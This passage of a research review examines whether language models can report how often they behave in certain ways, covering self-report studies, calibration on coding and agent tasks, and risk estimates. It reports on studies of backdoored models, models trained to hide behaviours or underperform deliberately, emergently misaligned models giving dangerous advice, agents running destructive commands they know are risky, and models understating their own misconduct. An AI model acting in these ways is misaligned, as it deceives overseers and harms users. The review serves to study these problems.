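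A tester can also ask a model to summarize the distribution of answers. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked models for the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, or for the share of people who would choose each option. They compared these estimates with 727 Americans' ratings of 144 moral scenarios and with a survey of family values in 32 countries. Both approaches captured the range of human opinion better than sampling the model repeatedly and treating each reply as one person's answer.

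These were estimates of other people's opinions, where a model can draw on what it has read about how people disagree. Dillion and colleagues found that the models predicted relatively well how much people would vary, but did much worse on questions about themselves, giving poorly calibrated estimates of their own error.

For a single yes/no behaviour, asking how much the rate varies between situations would be more useful than asking for a standard deviation, which follows from the rate. At a rate of 30%, it is always √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46. A model that gives in 30% of the time in every subject and one that gives in 60% of the time in half of the subjects and never in the rest both average 30%, but the standard deviation between subjects is 0 for the first and 30 points for the second. A tester could check the answer against the measured rates that Blandfort and Pawar use for their correlations.

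## Experiments that train models to predict themselves

If a model lacks knowledge of its own behaviour, rewording the question can't elicit it, but training might supply it. Some researchers *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) to give it a habit, then ask it about that habit. Others measure what a model already does and train it to report the results.

### Describing a trained habit

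Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to take risks, using examples in which the model always chose a gamble over a safe option, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The examples never described the model as a risk-taker. After checking that the model also took risks on new choices, the researchers asked it to describe itself, with no gamble in the conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. Owain Evans, the last author of *Tell me about yourself*, explained the experiment in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

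The training might have made the model call everyone a risk-taker, not just itself. When the researchers asked it about an unknown friend called Alice, it tended to describe her that way. They then added training examples in which other people, including Alice, made their own choices. After that, the model could describe itself as risk-taking and Alice as cautious.

Betley and colleagues also trained models with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that depends on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. These models gambled if the user's message included a greeting and chose the safe option otherwise. The researchers trained control models on similar data in which the greeting was unrelated to the choice. They then asked each model whether some incidental feature of the prompt changed its behaviour, and measured the probability it gave to "yes". On average across repeated training runs, the backdoored models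 gave "yes" a higher probability than the controls did. Evans sees some self-awareness in this, but he told Filan that a different set-up might not reproduce the result.

In a third experiment, models learned to write code with security flaws and then rated their own alignment from 0 to 100. They scored themselves well below the original model. Jan Betley, the first author, then asked everyday questions and found that the model sometimes gave malicious answers, such as telling a bored user to take a lot of sleeping pills. The low rating was evidence of a change that nobody had yet tested for, now known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made GPT-4.1 models misaligned and then realigned them. The models rated themselves as more harmful when misaligned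 than they did before or after.

A tester can't check an alignment score of 40 by counting outcomes, because the score isn't a frequency. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) used numbers that a tester can check. It fine-tuned models to choose between options using a randomly generated weight for each feature, for example counting a flat's size three times as much as its price. The models could then report the weights accurately, and further training improved their reports, even for some decisions they had not learned through fine-tuning. They couldn't have inferred random weights from general knowledge about AI assistants, whereas such knowledge seems to explain most of what Blandfort and Pawar's models got right about themselves.

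None of this shows that a model can estimate how often it does something. A model trained to gamble every time has a rate near 100%, so its average behavior and its most likely behavior are the same. Trained habits may also be unusually easy to report. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a single fixed vector to a model's activations could reproduce the whole effect. A model's ordinary tendency to give in to users may have no such simple form. Evans also concedes that another model could read the training data and describe the risk-taking model as well as it describes itself.

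### Reporting hidden behaviour

Models often fail to mention a trained behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. To address this, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave each of hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B a known behaviour. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a model, to make every copy describe its behaviour. On 56 other models that had learned to hide what they do, an auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

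False alarms were common, however. With the adapter attached, two models built to underperform deliberately claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but models without this behaviour also claimed it in 15.8%. If one model in ten underperforms deliberately, a single such claim raises the probability that a model does so from 10% to only about 19%.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a new adapter for each model they wanted to examine. They tested it on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, including a control with nothing hidden. The seven implanted behaviours were:

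- replying in French when a rare marker appears in the prompt
- slipping French phrases into an English reply
- formatting a reply as a computer terminal session
- turning a word-counting task into a request for cooperation
- answering trivia questions with confident falsehoods
- adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes
- answering questions about numbers with the names of former German cities

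The last three had spread beyond the training examples, to lies on other subjects, dangerous advice and German nationalism.

To build the adapter, Kutsyk and Zieliński take the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction associated with the behaviour. They then train the adapter on 37 generic questions, such as whether anything is unusual about the model's replies, while pushing the activations towards that direction. A further penalty stops the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by replying in French when it should say that it switches to French.

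They tested each model with 100 generic questions, asked five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. The hit rate can be much higher than the chance that a single answer is right. If each answer were right 20% of the time, independently of the others, 67% of questions would count as hits. The average also includes the control, whose only trait was a tendency towards thorough answers. That model mentioned the trait on 55% of questions without any adapter, and on 72% with the new one.

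Of the new adapter's answers, 29% named a behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59% of the older adapter's. When six people checked the judge's labels, the improvement shrank from a factor of 2 to a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7.

The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just the contents of its dataset. Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the test at five stages of training on the French-switching task, using the same data throughout. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model rarely switched on cue, and above 0.50 once it usually did.

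Even a correct report wouldn't give a tester the rate at which the behaviour occurs. The reports from both adapters often had the right behaviour but a made-up trigger. A model that answers in French whenever it sees a marker has a rate of 100% with the marker and 0% without it, so estimating its rate in ordinary use requires knowing the trigger.

### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to state numbers describing their existing behaviour. They used yes/no questions from 151 categories that Anthropic had generated with language models. Within a category, a model endorses the behaviour by answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. The main quantity to predict was the *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often the model endorses a behaviour when that requires a "yes" than when it requires a "no". If it endorses the behaviour in 80% of the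 "yes" cases and 55% of the "no" cases, the gap is 25 points. Different models answer "yes" at similar rates, but their gaps have little in common, so a model can't predict its own gap from general knowledge about AI assistants.

They built three training sets:

| What the model learns | Example question | Example label |
|---|---|---|
| Its rates | Several sample questions, then "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" | 83 |
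| Its deviations from a typical model | Several sample questions, then how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than a typical model | −17 |
| Properties of single answers | One prompt, then what the second word of its reply would be | The second word of a reply it actually gave |

The third set follows Binder and colleagues and has about 30,000 pairs. The next table gives the correlations after training on rates, for 40 categories held out of training. "New behaviour" is what the researchers measured after training, and "old behaviour" is what the labels described.

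| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All four models improved, and two came close to the noise ceiling of about 0.98. Training on deviations raised the correlation from +0.47 to +0.84 for Llama and from −0.12 to +0.58 for DeepSeek.

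These correlations show that the models learned where their gaps are larger, but they don't show that the stated levels are correct. The behaviour is also unusually simple, because each run is a yes/no answer to a questionnaire.

### The moving target

Training a model to state how often it does something can change how often it does it, as the last column of the table shows, because the same weights produce both its statements about itself and its behaviour. For example, researchers might measure a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time and train it to say "60". If the trained model answers "yes" only 45% of the time, its stated rate is 15 percentage points too high, although it was correct for the model the researchers measured.

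The researchers can measure again and train a fresh copy of the original model to say "45". In this invented example, a copy trained on the label *L* answers "yes" at a rate of 30 + *L*/4 percent:

| Round | Model states | Model does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 2 | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 1 point |

The rounds approach a *fixed point*, 40%, where training on the label produces a model whose behaviour matches the label. Repeated rounds work only if they reach such a point, and they may not. If training on *L* gave a rate of 100 − *L*, the behaviour would alternate between 60% and 40% forever. Even if the rounds succeed, the final model behaves differently from the original, which matters to a company that wanted to know about the original. Blandfort and Pawar report one round, after which Gemma was already close to a fixed point.

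The trained Llama's predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (+0.93) than with its old behaviour (+0.74). This suggests the opposite of their claim that Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Qwen's predictions, by contrast, correlate more strongly with its old behaviour.

A model's statements can apparently follow its behaviour even when the labels don't. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say, for example, whether its answer to an exam question would change if someone removed a hint. The labels always described the original model. To limit the drift, they added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

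$$\text{loss} = \text{error in explanations} + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{original answers} \,\|\, \text{current answers})$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Some drift remained. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better.

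Guo and colleagues think the effect depends on the labels staying close enough to the model's current behaviour during training. In one test, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched that behaviour and disappeared at 60%. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the learning rate produced evidence against it. The study covers only single answers, so it is unclear whether the rate a model states for a behaviour would likewise follow the actual rate as it changes.

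Adapters may offer a simpler solution. A tester could switch an adapter on for questions about the model and off while the model does its work. The weights that produce the behaviour would then stay the same, so the labels would remain valid. Blandfort and Pawar also trained adapters, but kept them on when they measured the behaviour again. Switching the adapter off for the work means that the model answering the questions differs slightly from the one being asked about, but this doesn't matter to a company that only wants an accurate rate.

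### Gains from more typical behaviour

Training can also improve a model's score by changing its behaviour and not its knowledge. Suppose a model describes AI assistants in general whenever someone asks about itself. If fine-tuning makes it behave more like other assistants, the same description will fit it better. The cross-model mean will improve as well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtract the improvement in the cross-model mean from the improvement in the self-reports. These are the changes in correlation on DiscrimEval, the discrimination test, after training on rates:

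| Model | Self-report | Cross-model mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.41 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.14 |

Only Gemma's result is convincing. DeepSeek's self-reports barely improved, and most of its difference comes from behaviour that became less typical. In a fuller comparison, Blandfort and Pawar's filter excludes the DiscrimEval results for Llama and Qwen because they are too noisy to score.

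The training on questionnaires did not reliably make self-reports about other behaviours more accurate. In the test of whether models cave to users, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from +0.06 to +0.29 for DeepSeek and hardly changed for Qwen. It fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and from 0.00 to −0.24 for Llama, so these two models became more likely to rate themselves firmest where they caved most.

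### Why predicting one answer doesn't teach a rate

Training on single answers made the models better at predicting single answers. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and three other models gained between 9 and 36 percentage points. But the same training left their estimates of rates almost unchanged. Llama's average self-report correlation went from +0.18 to +0.19, and the other three models' correlations changed by between −0.06 and +0.07. Training on rates improved answers about rates in similar questionnaires, but brought no consistent improvement when the models saw exact test items.

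Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the reply it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to its prediction. A rate over many situations depends on how the model would respond in all of them, so it isn't present in the activations for any one prompt. Training can then only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which won't help with other types.

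Their results on rates only partly fit this. The correlations of up to +0.95 were for categories the models hadn't seen in training, so the models must have learned more than a list of categories and numbers. But the training questions included sample items, and a model could work out how it would answer those and generalise from them.

Blandfort and Pawar propose a test of whether averaging is the obstacle. A tester would show the model every item in a condition at once and ask for the overall rate, then ask about each item separately and average the answers. Both methods give the model the same information, so a worse estimate from the single question would mean the model has trouble combining what it knows. Another option is to use a probe to look for the rate in the model's activations, which could show whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't report it.

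### Training with a scoring rule

Blandfort and Pawar trained their models to reproduce the exact label. If the label is "83", this method doesn't reward "82" for being close. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would, and researchers already use one to train a model's confidence in its answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method from Damani and colleagues (2025) in which the model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is correct. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

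$$c - (q - c)^2$$

Searches of arXiv found no 2026 paper that trains a model's stated rates for its other behaviour in this way.

The first term of the reward is essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that, in four of its comparisons, models trained with the Brier score as the only reward answered between 0.1% and 1.7% of questions correctly but had calibration errors below one percentage point. A model can be almost perfectly calibrated if it always answers incorrectly and predicts that it will.

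Training a model to estimate its own behaviour could also make it behave more predictably. For a behaviour with rate *y*, the expected Brier penalty includes *y*(1 − *y*) from the randomness of the runs. Changing the stated probability can't reduce this term, but training can remove it by moving the rate to 0% or 100%. A model that gives in to users 30% of the time and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21, while one that always gives in and says so has a penalty of zero. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure the rates on a frozen copy of the model and score only the stated probabilities against them.

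## Estimates of success, harm and other risky outcomes

People who deploy a model usually want to know whether it will finish a task and whether it will break something in the process. Software can grade many coding tasks, so the evidence on success is much better than the evidence on harm.

Researchers first asked models about single answers. In Anthropic's *Language models (mostly) know what they know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing one. The models predicted P(IK) well, and the skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated on those tasks. Later studies ask models about whole tasks, where success can depend on dozens of the model's own actions.

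### Accepting or declining a contract

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks in one attempt, then gave them the tasks in separate conversations. They kept reasoning off because a reasoning model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning before stating an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake.

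Most of the models still distinguished solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Like correlation, AUROC can be high even if every estimate is too high. Newer and larger models did not generally have less overconfidence or a higher AUROC. Only the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, and their AUROC also seemed to improve.

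In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

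Suppose a model states 80% for a task that it would solve 30% of the time:

$$\text{expected by the model: } 0.8 \times \$1 - 0.2 \times \$1 = +\$0.60$$

$$\text{true average: } 0.3 \times \$1 - 0.7 \times \$1 = -\$0.40$$

Suppose a model earns $1 for solving a task, loses $1 for failing, and gets nothing for declining. It should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. If an inflated estimate leads it to accept a task it solves 30% of the time, it loses 40 cents on average. If it states 95% for a task it solves 70% of the time, the error is harmless, because accepting is still the right choice and earns 40 cents on average. The error costs money only if the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If failure cost $4, that point would rise to 80%, and the same 95% estimate would lose the model 50 cents on average.

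The models saw the results of earlier contracts, so they could learn from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. By the fifth contract, it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and still earned about nothing. All the models remained overconfident after eight contracts.

The models whose profits rose most, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, gained mainly by declining more contracts. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. Declining at random would have earned them nothing, so they must already have been able to rank the tasks to some extent. For example, a model that accepts the half of the contracts it rates itself most likely to complete, and solves 65% of those, earns 15 cents per contract offered. The same model would earn nothing if it accepted every contract, even though its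 ranking ability would be unchanged.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions given their inflated estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its estimate was above a threshold and declined them otherwise, which suggests that the stated probabilities are connected to its behaviour. However, each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have chosen a decision to match the estimate.

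Their other test of rationality is weaker than it looks. They calculate how much a model values each level of wealth, *u*(*w*), by assuming that it is indifferent when its estimate equals its threshold *p*. This gives

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[u(w) - u(w-1)\big]$$

The calculated value always rises with wealth because the fraction is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. They count this rise as a sign of rationality, but it would occur whichever thresholds the model used. The formula also treats a threshold above 50% as risk aversion. At a threshold of 70%, each extra dollar is worth only 43% as much as the one before. But a model could also use that threshold because it has noticed that its estimates are too high.

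### Estimates during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models multi-step software problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. AUROC was significantly higher at the end than after the first step for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC, but then slowly gained confidence on the ones they would fail. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

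Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after seeing the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
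| The same, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini's estimate of 99% is 77 points above its success rate. Accurate mode-type reports are never off by more than 50 points, so they can't explain this estimate either.

Seeing the finished solution didn't help the models tell successes from failures. Estimates made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example), but none of the differences was significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one case where the solution failed, a copy that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named a specific risk, while a copy that saw the solution estimated 82%.

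The estimates mostly fell as the work progressed, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates rose in the other study. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17%, which was too low. The estimates fell about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones, so a company couldn't use the drop to decide when to stop an agent. The two studies may disagree because the agents in one rated their own work as they did it, while fresh copies in the other rated the work from a record. The models and tasks also differed.

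### Correcting the estimates

A tester who has a record of past results can easily correct the average level of a model's stated probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while telling the model to look for bugs reduced the error only to 0.30.

The curve doesn't change the order of the estimates, though. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would mostly lie close to the average success rate of 35%, so they would be little help in choosing tasks for the agent. The bug-hunting prompt, unlike the curve, could help separate successes from failures. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more for failures than for successes, but with so few tasks this could be chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

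Training may improve how the estimates rank attempts as well as their overall level. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The reward for each estimate was its Brier score against the attempt's eventual outcome, reversed so that higher was better. In a text-based game about household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

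The trained model could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara also compared trained estimates on recorded attempts with a predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written. That predictor did better in two of three environments, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.86 against 0.68 and 0.72 for the trained estimates. A company should check whether such a simple predictor would work as well before paying for this kind of training.

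### Knowing that an action is dangerous

A model can also take an action that it identifies as harmful when asked. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Models classify this command as dangerous, but may run such commands when they work as agents.

The researchers collected 328 records of agents doing something risky with simulated tools, and built three tests from each:

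| Test | What the model does | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judges a short description of the situation and the action | Over 98% |
| Identification | Judges the full record of what the agent did | 60–88% |
| Execution | Takes over just before the risky action | 5–26% |

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. More capable models didn't have a clearly smaller gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it.

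The design exaggerates the contrast between the first two tests and the execution test. Every record contained a risky action, so a model that called everything risky would score perfectly on the first two. The researchers also chose these records because agents had already behaved dangerously in them. Their grader flagged 56% of the original pool of 934 records, compared with a failure rate of about 87% in the execution test.

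As in Yang and Zhang's experiments, nobody asked the models to predict their own behaviour. A model with good self-knowledge could say both that a command is dangerous and that it would probably run that command.

Part of the gap seems to arise because the agent doesn't consider safety unless something prompts it to. In a further comparison of eight models, adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average pass rate in the execution test from 14% to 45%. Having the same model review each proposed action and reject risky ones raised it to 69%.

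Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They presented the same situation either as a safety question, with the answers ALLOW and BLOCK, or as a choice between tool calls. A probe could still read safety information from the activations while the model was choosing a tool. The researchers then altered the activations to push the model's verdict towards BLOCK. This affected the choice of tool only 1–4% as much as a change designed to influence that choice directly. Making a model better at judging safety may therefore do little for its behaviour unless something else, such as a reviewer that can reject actions, connects the judgement to the action. The study measured how strongly the models preferred each action but didn't let them carry it out.

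A short search found no 2026 study in which agents state a numerical probability of harm before acting and researchers then count how often harm occurs. The closest result is in *Under the Influence* (2026), where agents rated an adviser's suggestion from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal) before following it. The agents could tell malicious suggestions (average rating −0.47) from helpful ones (0.54), but these ratings are not probabilities, so researchers cannot check them against how often harm occurs.

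### One ruinous run in a hundred

As with the refund agent in the earlier example, a report of the most likely outcome hides rare losses, and some of these can be ruinous. Suppose an agent deletes old files to free up disk space, which saves an engineer $20 worth of time. In 99 runs out of 100 it does no damage, but in the other it destroys a customer database, which costs $50,000. The average loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 per run. A company that asks the agent for the probability of damage could get any of these answers:

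| Kind of report | Stated probability | Expected loss per run, according to the report | Does the clean-up seem worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-type | 1% | $500 | No |
| Mode-type | 0% | $0 | Yes |
| Single-draw | 0% in 99 askings out of 100, otherwise 100% | $0 or $50,000 | Yes, in 99 askings out of 100 |
| Policy answer ("I would never delete customer data") | 0% | $0 | Yes |

If the company relies on the mode-type report for 1,000 runs, it will save $20,000 and lose about $500,000, even though the report is right about 99% of individual runs. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate their own misconduct, which suggests that a model could realistically answer 0%.

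The estimate also has to be very precise. The clean-up is worthwhile only if the probability of damage is below $20/$50,000, or 0.04%. To establish that by testing, the company would need about 7,500 runs without an accident.

When an event has a 1% chance of happening, the Brier score hardly distinguishes an answer of 0% (0.0100 on average) from the correct answer of 1% (0.0099). Log loss is more suitable because it infinitely penalises a model that answers exactly 0% for something that then happens.

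If a model reports only the most likely outcome, a tester might learn more by asking about a series of runs. If the runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first exceeds 50% at *n* = 69. A model whose reports accurately reflect this rate should predict no accident in 60 runs but at least one in 80. The tester can then estimate the rate as roughly 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs at which the prediction changes. This is only a proposal, and it wouldn't work on a model that gives policy answers.

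Some designs for safer agents estimate the probability of an error separately from its severity. Before a tool call runs, *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that the call is wrong by the seriousness of the consequences. The system can then go ahead, check further, try the action in a sandbox, ask the user, seek approval or stop. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) also weighs errors by their consequences. Because models are overconfident, it uses the model's stated confidence as only one input to a separate estimate. Keeping probability and severity separate lets testers correct the probability using recorded errors, while the company decides how much each kind of damage matters.

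*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that good estimates for single actions don't necessarily give a good estimate for the whole task. If each of 40 steps has a 1% risk of serious error, the risk of at least one such error is 33% if the errors are independent, but 1% if they share a single cause and always occur together.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Testers can measure how often a model destroys a database in a sandbox, but not how often AI would cause a catastrophe over the next thirty years. If a model estimates the probability of such a catastrophe at 5%, testers have no measured rate to compare it with, though they can still check whether the estimate is consistent with the rules of probability.

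The simplest check is to repeat the question in new conversations. If the answers range from 1% to 40%, no single answer deserves much weight. But stable answers are little evidence that the estimate is accurate, as Contreras's questionnaires showed.

Answers to related questions should also be consistent. For example, the probabilities that a catastrophe happens and that it doesn't must add up to one. If a model gives 20% and 90%, subtracting 5 percentage points from each makes them consistent and slightly reduces the total squared error whichever outcome occurs. However, the correction can't show whether 15% is close to the true probability.

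Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used more demanding checks in 2024. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

All four models gave inconsistent answers, with errors similar to those that people make. Larger models were more consistent.

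Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they imagined a few cases, counted how often the event occurred, and then moved the result towards 50%. A rival explanation based on random noise fits the results about as well. If *θ* is the underlying estimate, *N* the number of imagined cases and *β* the strength of the pull towards 50%, the average answer is

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

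With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, an underlying estimate of 1% becomes an answer of 10.8%. The 99% estimate that the event won't happen becomes 89.2%, so the two answers still add up to 100%. A model can therefore pass the simplest consistency check while overstating the probability of a rare catastrophe by a factor of about ten. The longer sum does reveal the problem. If the three underlying estimates are 1%, 2% and 3%, the model answers 10.8%, 11.6% and 12.4%, and the first two minus the third comes to 10 points instead of zero.

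A tester can also change details that don't affect the probability. The prompt might say that the reader is a researcher or a politician, or ask the model to reassure them. If the request for reassurance lowers the estimate from 10% to 3%, the answer depends partly on what the reader seems to want to hear. Each version needs a new conversation, because a model may infer from a repeated question that its first answer was unwelcome.

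A model could pass all of these checks by repeating a figure common in its training data, so the checks are more useful for detecting bad estimates than for confirming good ones.

### Forecasts of world events

Forecasts of elections, prices or new laws are different because researchers can score them once the outcome is known. AI systems have become very good at making them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

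A more recent comparison avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5th, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

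The best forecasting bots supplement a language model's answers, for example by combining several models, searching the news or correcting the resulting probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that corrected its probabilities statistically and matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but did worse than prediction markets on a harder set of questions. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

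Basic inconsistency may also have become less common since 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. He works with a company that builds such agents, and this is his impression, not a measurement.

Systems built on language models can produce useful probabilities for world events when they have relevant evidence and a record of past results. Models' poor estimates of their own behaviour therefore can't all come from a general inability to express uncertainty in numbers.

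For risks without such a record, researchers can test the same method on a similar question with a known answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had a panel of five AI personas estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The panel's calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest miss came when the agent was better than any the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe requires extrapolating much further, from a record that contains no catastrophes.
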